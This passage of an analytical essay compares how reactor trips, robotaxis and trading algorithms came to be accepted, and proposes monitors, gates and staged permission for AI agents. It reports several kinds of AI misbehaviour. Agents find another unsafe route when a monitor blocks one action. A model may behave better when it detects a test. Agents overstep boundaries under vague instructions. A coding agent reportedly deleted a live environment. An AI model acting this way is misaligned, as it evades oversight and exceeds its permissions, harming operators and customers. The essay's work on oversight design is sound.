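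The comparison probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. The researchers counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, but only the human crashes that people did report, and about half of all crashes never reach the police. However, the study depends on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. No other company does this, so nobody can say how often other driverless cars crash. Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the vehicles they studied and warn that reading crash reports one by one won't work for a much larger fleet.

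Waymo's researchers have published their own comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal. The newest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85 percent fewer serious injuries and 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers.

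By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles. Using the same methods, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries, almost exactly the outside figure, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. The larger reduction is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. If the true average were above nine, a count as low as three would be unlikely, so the reduction is very probably at least 85 percent. The figures include people outside the car, who never agreed to share the road with it. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers.

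Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers might have about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo had no deaths over that distance, its true rate could still be 1.1 per 100 million miles by the 3/*n* rule, which is close to the human rate.

The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it would like to compare its crash rate with that of unimpaired, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The comparison depends on which humans are chosen, as it did with the Uber safety driver in Tempe.

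### How California grants permission, and takes it back

California has the most developed rules for these cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the driving, and its Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger service. Under the rules described in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each stage requires 50,000 miles of testing for a light vehicle, and the company must also prepare a safety case.

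Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety by itself. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison had about four police-reported crashes per million miles, or 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A car that crashed three times as often would still have a better than even chance of finishing a stage without a crash. So the safety case has to provide most of the evidence at the start, and statistics like Waymo's can only confirm or refute it years later.

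The rules also make the company responsible for its cars. Police can send it a notice when one of them breaks a traffic law. The company must answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds and direct its cars out of a closed area within two minutes of an order from local emergency officials. A company that handles this responsibility badly can lose its permits. The California State Assembly records that Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, lost its permits for both driverless testing and deployment. One of its cars had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and the DMV accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

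Waymo lost permission to drive on California freeways in November 2026. It had carried the public on freeways only since November 2025, and its crash comparisons leave them out because it has driven relatively little there. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides because its cars had trouble with construction zones, and in June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work areas more than a dozen times. It later resumed the rides. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. Potter gives this history in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

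California's DMV barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere else too, but could still operate on city streets. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that before the cars can return to California's freeways, the company must prove they can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. This works much like a trip and reset for a whole fleet, because part of the operating domain closes while the rest stays open, and reopening the closed part requires a deliberate human decision.

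*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed lanes and over cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. These recalls are software updates, and it's hard to know in advance whether one will work. Waymo had already issued one in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began examining whether that fix had worked, since most of the reported incidents came after it. The fleet has been growing, so this doesn't show that the fix did nothing. But engineers could check Boeing's repair to MCAS by reading the new rule, whereas to check a fix to a learned driver they have to keep watching how it behaves around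 school buses.

### Trading under the market access rule

Trading software has wide freedom to act, but the weakest justification for it of the four. A broker's program may receive an instruction to buy 10,000 shares, split it into hundreds of small orders, and choose the time, price and exchange for each. Other programs decide what to buy. No person approves the individual orders, and much of the need for speed exists only because rival firms' computers are fast too.

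In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. According to Mondaq's summary, it requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that deal with erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders beyond preset credit and capital limits. Seward & Kissel, a law firm, says the aim is to stop a broker from endangering itself, other traders or "the stability of the financial system". The rule limits the orders these programs can send without regulating how they choose them, and the SEC doesn't examine the programs one by one. A firm can therefore run a program that loses money every day, provided it stays within the limits.

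Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule. Its faulty software went live on 1 August 2012 and couldn't recognise when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. The firm was trying to fill only 212 customer orders, according to the Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, but the software sent four million orders, or about 19,000 for each customer order. According to the SEC's order, quoted by Courthouse News, Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it hadn't meant to buy and a bet of about $3.15 billion against 74 others.

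Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but it wasn't linked to the system that sent orders, so orders didn't stop automatically when the firm passed its own capital limits, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains. If the positions built up steadily, they grew by almost $150 million a minute, so a working $50 million limit would have blocked further orders within about 20 seconds.

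Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the losses before the market opened, when one of the firm's systems sent them 97 automated emails that referred to the router and identified an error. The firm didn't act on them. The SEC notes that Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts. Knight paid a $12 million penalty on top of the $460 million it had already lost. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* includes among its lessons for other brokers that controls should halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

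It isn't clear that anyone ever decided unsupervised trading was acceptable. Computers had taken over much of the market years before the rule, and by then the regulator was in effect deciding how to contain a practice it could no longer easily ban. Nobody had to show that an algorithm traded better than a person before using it, so its acceptance looks more like custom than like the licensing of a reactor.

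Algorithmic trading can be defended on its merits. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* that algorithms narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices on the New York Stock Exchange, especially for large companies, which makes trading cheaper for everyone. But this evidence covers the market as a whole and was gathered after algorithms were already in use, so it doesn't show whether Knight's program was fit to run on that morning in August.

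### What the accepted machines have in common

The table below sets these machines beside a reactor trip.

| Feature | Reactor trip | Auto GCAS | Autoland | Driverless taxi | Trading algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time for a human | Yes | Yes | No, but there may be no able pilot | Only in some emergencies | Yes, largely because rivals are fast |
| Narrow scope | Yes | Yes | Yes, one emergency landing | One task, in endlessly varied situations | Orders only |
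| Advance specification | Yes | Yes | Mostly; the airport is left open | No, much of the driving is learned | The limits, but not each trade |
| Verification | Yes | Yes, in flight tests | Yes, before certification | Yes, strongest on city streets | Weak; firms check their own controls |
| Orientation toward stopping | Yes | No | No | No, though it can often pull over | No, though limits block orders |
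| Human reset | Yes | No, control returns by itself | Yes, after landing | After serious trouble | After a limit blocks trading |

None of the four newer systems works mainly by stopping something. Anyone whose only objection to agents is that they initiate actions would also have to object to Autoland and driverless taxis.

Convenience and cost can also justify letting a machine act unsupervised, even when there is no split-second deadline and a mistake could kill someone. A driverless taxi company could put a safety driver in every car, but doesn't because the wages would wipe out the savings. Defenders of AI agents can fairly make this argument, which is stronger than any they can base on airbags.

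Reactor trips left open whether a machine that outperforms its supervisor also needs a trigger and response that people fixed beforehand. Driverless taxis show that it doesn't always, since regulators allow them even though people specified little of their driving in advance.

Doing better than a person isn't necessarily enough. Waymo's cars had an excellent record on city streets, but California still took them off the freeways after incidents in which, by the company's account of the closure on Highway 101, nobody was hurt and nothing collided. The record was good evidence of how the cars drove on streets, but little evidence of how they would handle lanes full of cones at 65 miles per hour.

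These machines usually have three things in common. The machine works inside a boundary that someone can state, such as an approved aircraft model, a set of city streets or a capital limit. Most of the evidence for it comes from inside that boundary. An organisation that regulators or commanders can find has to answer for what the machine does. Trading is an exception to the second, which is one more reason to treat it as a poor model. Knight's case also shows that a written boundary does little good if it isn't connected to the machine.

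There is a reason for each of these features. Evidence covers only the conditions in which people collected it, a boundary keeps the machine within those conditions, and someone has to hear about failures and be able to fix them. Still, four cases can't prove that any of the features is necessary, and some future machine might be acceptable without one of them.

### Driverless cars as the precedent for agents

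A defender of agents could argue from the driverless taxi rather than the reactor, since the taxi is the closest match on the list. It runs on learned models, meets situations nobody foresaw, and chooses its own steps for hours at a time, all among strangers who haven't consented. Society accepted it because it hurts fewer people than the human drivers it replaces. By the same reasoning, society should accept agents if they come to make fewer mistakes than human assistants.

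The usual answer is that driving is one task with one measurable harm. Crashes leave wreckage and police reports, and the standard measure is crashes per mile, so the IIHS researchers could compare Waymo's record with 222 billion miles of human driving. An agent that books flights and edits contracts has no equivalent of a mile. Suppose it completes 10,000 tasks, pays five wrong bills and sends two private files to the wrong people. It's hard to say whether that is better than a human assistant, because hardly any employers record how often assistants make such mistakes, and there is no obvious way to weigh wrong bills against a leaked medical file.

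That answer oversimplifies driving. Waymo's safety figures count crashes, so they would look just as good if its cars entered closed lanes or passed school buses every day without hitting anyone. Paoletto also mentions driverless cars that stopped at intersections during a power cut. Regulators had to judge these failures separately, with no agreed way to add them to the crash rate. If they can do that for cars, the fact that agents can cause several kinds of harm is not in itself a reason to refuse them autonomy.

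It helps that self-driving cars make their mistakes in public. Another driver filmed the Waymo on Interstate 280, and the police were in front of it. An agent that misreads a contract does so inside its owner's account, where the mistake may go unnoticed until it has consequences.

The taxi precedent fits an agent with a single job much better. A company could run an agent on the same invoice work its clerks do and compare their error rates. If the agent made fewer errors, that would support letting it pay invoices, but not letting it handle the company's legal correspondence, much as Waymo's record supports letting it drive on the streets where it built that record.

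Extending permission takes time even for a company with Waymo's record. On 28 January 2026, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve a revised passenger safety plan so that it could serve more of the state and use a new vehicle, the Ojai. The commission agreed on 14 August, after the DMV had approved the larger area and the vehicle (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026). Waymo needed these approvals even though the task was still driving. In the same six and a half months, an agent's developer might replace the model and connect it to hundreds of new apps without asking anyone for approval.

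## What an agent would have to show

Companies could give AI agents permission piece by piece, as California does with Waymo, and decide on one function at a time.

Suppose a retailer runs its website on 400 servers. It connects an agent to their security logs and allows it only to disconnect a single server from the network when it detects malware. An on-call engineer currently does this job and takes about 20 minutes to respond to an alert, during which the malware can spread. The retailer is also considering a second agent, built on the same model, to repair faulty servers by any means.

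### Which features are required

The accepted machines differ so much that a machine can't need every feature of a reactor trip to be accepted. Some features are required, but others can be replaced with a substitute.

| Condition | Grade | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| A reason to skip human review | Required, but urgency can be replaced by low stakes or a costly review | Measured response times, or an estimate of the worst loss |
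| Bounded scope | Required | A list of permitted actions that separate software enforces |
| Advance specification | Partly replaceable by test results | A written trigger and response, or many realistic cases with known right answers |
| Reliability in the operating domain | Required | Enough trials of the same version in the conditions of real use |
| Tolerable false actions | Required | The measured rate and cost of false actions, including many at once |
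| Independence | Required for every safeguard that people rely on | Tests in which the safeguard works while the agent is faulty or switched off |
| Human reset, review and a responsible party | Reset is sometimes replaceable, the others are required | Complete logs, practice runs, and a named person with the power to stop the agent |

The table has no row for whether a system is designed mainly to stop things, because Autoland and driverless taxis show that this isn't essential. Stopping is useful mainly because an unnecessary stop tends to do little harm.

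The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Someone whose agent sorts holiday photographs needs a backup and little else. The retailer needs more, starting with proof that an attack would leave the engineer too little time to decide. It can time how fast a harmless test program spreads between servers on an isolated copy of its network. If that takes two hours, the engineer has time to decide, and the agent should only raise the alarm.

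A boundary can be wide, like Waymo's map of city streets, but something has to keep the machine inside it. A written instruction isn't enough, because agents sometimes break instructions. The retailer could instead put a small program, or gate, between the agent and the network. Only the gate has the password for disconnecting servers. It accepts the name of one server, checks the name against a list, and refuses to disconnect another until an engineer has looked at the first. The retailer can test the gate by sending it every kind of request it should refuse.

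People have specified the agent's response in advance but only part of its trigger, because the model judges what counts as malware. Tests on realistic cases can make up for much of the missing specification, as they do for automatic emergency brakes. They can't replace specification entirely, because testers can't tell a success from a failure unless someone has said beforehand which actions would be right.

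The agent also shouldn't run on the servers it protects, because malware that took one over could then switch the agent off. After each disconnection, an engineer examines the server and decides whether to reconnect it. A machine can sometimes hand back control without a reset, as Auto GCAS does, but that works because the pilot is there to take over, and nobody is sitting at the retailer's server.

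Finally, somebody must answer for the agent. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, argues that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. Naming someone achieves little if they can't prevent the harm. After the Tempe crash, the safety driver, who should have been watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber, although only Uber could have changed the software.

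### Testing the agent that disconnects servers

The retailer begins by running the agent for 90 days without connecting it to the gate, and records what it would have done. Over those 36,000 server-days, it would have disconnected nine healthy servers, which works out at about 36 a year. Other servers take over most of the work when one is missing, so a false disconnection costs only $2,000. The yearly cost is about $73,000. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

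Missed infections are harder to count. The retailer has about four infections a year, so it would need 75 years to see 300. It can instead release 300 harmless test programs on isolated copies of its servers. If the agent catches them all, it probably misses no more than 1 percent of infections that resemble the tests, by the 3/*n* rule.

Real malware may look different, so the true rate could be much worse. But suppose an infection costs $500,000 if it spreads for 20 minutes, and next to nothing if the agent stops it at once. Without the agent, four infections a year would cost $2 million. Even if the agent missed half of them, the yearly loss would fall to about $1.1 million, including the cost of false disconnections. When the agent misses an infection, the retailer still has its engineer and is no worse off than before. The new risk comes from false disconnections, so the retailer should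 examine those most closely.

With four real infections and 36 false alarms a year, only about one disconnection in ten responds to a real infection. That is enough for an ordinary server, where the threshold F / (F + M) is 2,000 divided by 502,000, or 0.4 percent. But one of the 400 servers handles payments, and disconnecting it by mistake would cost $300,000, which raises its threshold to 37.5 percent. The agent's alarms aren't reliable enough for that server, so an engineer should decide, and the retailer leaves it off the gate's list.

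The limit of one server at a time guards against a mistake that affects them all. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software wrongly flagged an essential Windows file as a virus, and thousands of computers shut down or kept restarting. The retailer's agent could misjudge a routine update in the same way and try to disconnect all 399 servers on the list. But if malware reaches two servers together, the limit means the second has to wait for the engineer. A retailer that often saw such attacks might allow three disconnections at a time.

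### Repairing the fault by any means

The second agent uses the same model but fails several of the conditions. It has no list of permitted actions, and nobody has specified a response beyond getting the server to work. A mistaken action could do harm with no obvious limit, since "any means" includes deleting customer records. The agent also lacks the first agent's reason for acting alone, because the repair can usually wait until morning. Once a server is off the network, the malware can't spread from it, and the other servers keep the website running.

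Recent tests suggest that open-ended repair is still unreliable. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) put faults into working copies of real business software and gave agents an hour to fix each one. A repair passed only if the service recovered under continuing traffic and the agent did no damage. They checked this by restarting the affected service or triggering the fault again, and by confirming that protected data was intact and the agent had stayed within its permitted scope. The best of ten set-ups passed 64.3 percent of the time.

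*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents continuously, with about sixty overlapping faults in an hour. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often traced a fault to its cause, but almost never repaired it in the four to twelve minutes before the researchers removed it. Few companies have this many faults in an hour, so this is a stress test more than a forecast. On single faults, success rates in *SREGym* (2026) ranged from 40.4 to 78.5 percent. The researchers attribute the highest rate to a mechanism that lets the agent undo a failed repair and try again.

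Even 78.5 percent falls short of the lowest safety integrity level. A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a safe repair. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which 39.5 to 62 percent of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. In another, agents given vague instructions overstepped a boundary in more than half the runs. On live databases, human administrators repaired 93.4 percent of faults safely, compared with 17.9 percent for the best automated method. Newer models may narrow these gaps quickly, but their developers would have to demonstrate that improvement on tests that check for damage as well as recovery.

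A disputed case at Amazon shows what "any means" can include. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes to a live system in December 2025. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost access to a service for 13 hours. Amazon blames user error and calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A gate that blocked the deletion of live systems would probably have helped whichever account is right.

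Sharma and Pursiainen make a similar distinction for critical infrastructure. They would let AI act on its own when it has milliseconds to stabilise a power grid, provided it has preset limits and a fallback. For restoring service afterwards, they want a person to approve each high-consequence step before the system carries it out.

A narrower repair could still qualify. The retailer might let the agent replace an infected server's software with last night's verified copy, using a script that engineers have tested. It would know in advance what the action does, what data would be lost and how to undo it. The repair would be a separate function with its own trial and permission.

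### Permission for a function

The same model can therefore be fit to disconnect a server alone and unfit to repair one alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one that only does arithmetic can run alone. The paper also proposes that an independent body issue certificates describing how autonomously an agent behaves.

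A permission for the retailer's agent might allow version 3.1 to disconnect any one of 399 listed servers when it detects malware, and require an engineer to check the result before the agent disconnects another. If the retailer installs a better model, the limits can stay the same, but the trial has to start again.

A strong general record is some evidence that a model can do an easy task, but models can fail at tasks that look easier than ones they do well. The retailer also needs a figure for false disconnections on its own servers, which no general test of ability can provide.

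Even in the narrow role, a general model is harder to approve than a small program built only to detect malware. The model reads ordinary text, including text from the infected server that an attacker may have written. It can also do many things besides detect malware, and the retailer must show that the gate blocks them all. It may produce different outputs from the same logs on different days, or distinguish a drill from a real infection.

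The general model is therefore worth using only if it saves more than its extra testing costs. Suppose a simpler detector misses 10 percent of infections and causes ten false disconnections a year, and these errors cost the retailer $220,000. If the general model misses 3 percent and causes 36 false disconnections, its errors cost about $132,000, a saving of $88,000 a year. For small companies, that might not cover the extra testing unless the developer runs most of the tests once for all its customers.

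### A simple monitor around a complex controller

People who cite reactors in defence of autonomous agents could also use them to argue for putting fast automatic stops around the agent. Aircraft engineers have a well-developed version of this called *runtime assurance*. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify flies the aircraft while a simple monitor keeps checking it. If the aircraft gets too close to a limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler, verified backup. Ancel (2022) explains that the monitor must be independent, less complex than the system it checks, and less likely to fail.

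The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), using the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was sophisticated new software, and its secondary controller used the control laws of the older 747.

A technical standard from ASTM (2021) applies the method to drones. Its worked examples include an AI autopilot and a ground-collision avoidance system like Auto GCAS. When the monitor detects that the complex function is malfunctioning or making the aircraft unsafe, the standard requires it to disengage that function and start a recovery function.

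Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a computer proof tool to establish when such a switch is safe. The work, done at NASA, requires three things to be true:

1. The aircraft starts in a safe condition.
2. Between one check and the next, the complex controller can't take the aircraft beyond the point from which the backup could still save it.
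3. From any such point, the backup keeps the aircraft safe.

One of their examples is a drone that must stay at least 20 metres behind another. Suppose it can fly up to 10 metres per second faster than the drone in front and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. The monitor checks the gap every half second. In the worst case, the drone gains 5 metres before the next check and another 10 while it slows down, so the monitor must switch to the backup when the gap is 35 metres or less. With ten checks a second, 31 metres would be enough.

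This calculation uses the drone's top speed and its brakes, not how the AI chooses its path, so the drone would keep its distance even if the AI chose badly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the same arrangement for other machines that contain learned models, because such systems cannot yet be completely verified.

### The brakes Uber switched off

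The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had a protective system of this kind. Volvo had fitted it with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had designed its test cars so that this braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains what happened with the braking off.

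Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but whenever it reclassified her it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. (The 1.3 seconds in earlier accounts came from the preliminary report.)

Even then the car didn't brake hard. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, so it had added a one-second delay in which the software checked the danger or the driver could take over. The driver got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would avoid the crash altogether. By then it was too late to avoid the crash, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before the impact.

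Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own system switched on. The car braked 1.4 seconds before the predicted impact and avoided her in 17 of them. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. These results come from the manufacturer and assume perfect sensors. The real car was travelling at about 43 or 44 miles per hour, and Volvo had designed its pedestrian detection for speeds up to 43. The system might have done worse on the night, but it would have given her a much better chance.

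Uber's emergency response relied on the same software that had failed to interpret the scene correctly, so one error disabled both the driving and the protection. Volvo's system would have assessed the scene independently. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's warnings and braking without fully replacing them, which "removed a layer of safety redundancy".

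The companies had reasons for not running both systems together. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Separate protection therefore needs its own sensors and clear priority over the controller's commands. The retailer's gate should likewise run on its own machine and keep its own log, and the agent should have no way to change the gate's list.

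### Monitors for software agents

Researchers have begun to build similar monitors for software agents. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) turns a company's written policy into precise rules that a program can check. An airline's policy might require an agent to confirm, before it cancels a reservation, that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. A language model drafts the rules, and people compare them with the policy clause by clause.

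Before the agent acts, it writes a plan, and a proof program checks that the plan can't break a rule or get stuck. While the agent works, a monitor checks every action and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can then look in the plan for another way to proceed.

In tests on 207 tasks with four models, the monitored agents never broke a rule. With the best competing method, agents followed all the rules at most 93 percent of the time. The monitored agents also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as with the best alternative. The perfect score shows that the monitor works, but it is less surprising than it sounds because the researchers scored the agents on the same rules the monitor enforces. A harmful action that no rule mentions would still count as acceptable. The higher completion rate is more impressive, since an agent often can't finish its task after being blocked.

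*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one that illustrates that problem. In that study, a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe action, the agent often found another unsafe way to reach its goal. In another study, monitoring reduced household agents' unsafe actions by 65 percent. The reviewers rate the certainty of most such findings as very low, because each depends on one or two studies of narrow tasks.

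A drone's monitor has a backup that can take over and fly safely. Software agents often have no comparable backup, so a refund interrupted partway stays unfinished. Soteria's checked plan is a partial substitute. The retailer's first agent hardly needs a backup, because its task is a single action, and if its request is refused, the server stays connected and an engineer is on the way.

Writing the rules is difficult too. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models translated ordinary instructions into a formal language with the right meaning only 25 to 34 percent of the time. If a company skipped the human check, its monitor might strictly enforce the wrong rules. Rules that are too general also cause false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which generic rules flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs. At that rate, a company with 1,000 harmless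 runs a day would get 293 false alarms a day, and its staff would soon stop reading them.

### Harms that a monitor can't measure

A more basic objection is that a monitor needs something to measure. It can measure reactor pressure or the distance between two drones. But suppose an agent answers customers' letters and wrongly tells a widow that she has no claim on her husband's insurance. The letter has a normal length, goes to the right address and breaks no rule about payments, so nothing in the data distinguishes it from a correct one.

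*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody designing an agent can list all the ways it may fail, and that no single layer of protection can catch every failure. An experiment in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) supports the objection. Its monitor checked the record of an agent's work for signs of trouble in about seven millionths of a second. It could catch errors in running software tools but was bad at identifying wrong answers. The monitor withheld the agent's answer on 186 tasks. When the agent was run again without the monitor, it got 100 of those tasks wrong. Withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones. Some of that difference came from ordinary variation between runs, but a useful monitor should have done clearly better than chance.

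Monitors can still limit harms that they don't detect. A program that can't distinguish a good refund from a bad one can cap refunds at $20 each and $500 a day. It can also hold letters for an hour so that people have time to find a mistake. A second AI model could read each letter, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

None of this helps much when a single action can do serious harm, as with the widow's letter. For such actions, the evidence has to come from the agent's own record, which experts must establish by checking a large sample of its letters. Until they have, a person should read each letter before it goes out.

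### Earning autonomy step by step

The most practical way to collect such a record is to widen an agent's permission gradually. The retailer's plan for its first agent might have four stages:

1. The agent only records which servers it would disconnect.
2. It asks to disconnect a server, and an engineer decides.
3. It acts alone on the 50 least important servers, and an engineer reviews every case the next morning.
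4. It acts alone on all 399 listed servers, one at a time.

This staged approach has a big advantage over a single test before release, because the evidence comes from the retailer's own servers while mistakes are still cheap. At the third stage, the agent would cause four or five false disconnections a year, at a cost of about $9,000. The staged approach is also fairer to agents than always requiring human approval, because a good agent can show that it no longer needs that approval.

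The retailer should write the rules for moving between stages before it starts. Before the third stage, it might require 300 drills without a miss and at most one false disconnection per 3,000 server-days. Two false disconnections in a week, or a new model, would send the agent back to the second stage. Someone other than the manager whose budget benefits should decide whether the agent advances. Otherwise, the company will be tempted to find reasons to promote an agent that almost passed.

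The retailer also counts a bad request against the agent when an engineer refuses it at the second stage and no server goes down. Otherwise, an agent that made 40 requests, ten of them wrong, would seem to have a perfect record if the engineer refused all ten.

Rare disasters are the hardest problem for this method. A trial of a few months can't reveal a mistake that happens once in ten years, and a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better at the second stage than at the fourth. The limits on what the agent can do therefore have to stay in place after it has earned more freedom. For example, the gate should remain even if a good record justifies adding servers to its list.

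The repair agent could go through the same stages one kind of repair at a time, beginning with restarting a program or restoring last night's copy. Over several years it might earn permission for most of the repairs an engineer now makes. The instruction to use any means could never pass the first stage, because the retailer would have no list of actions to test.
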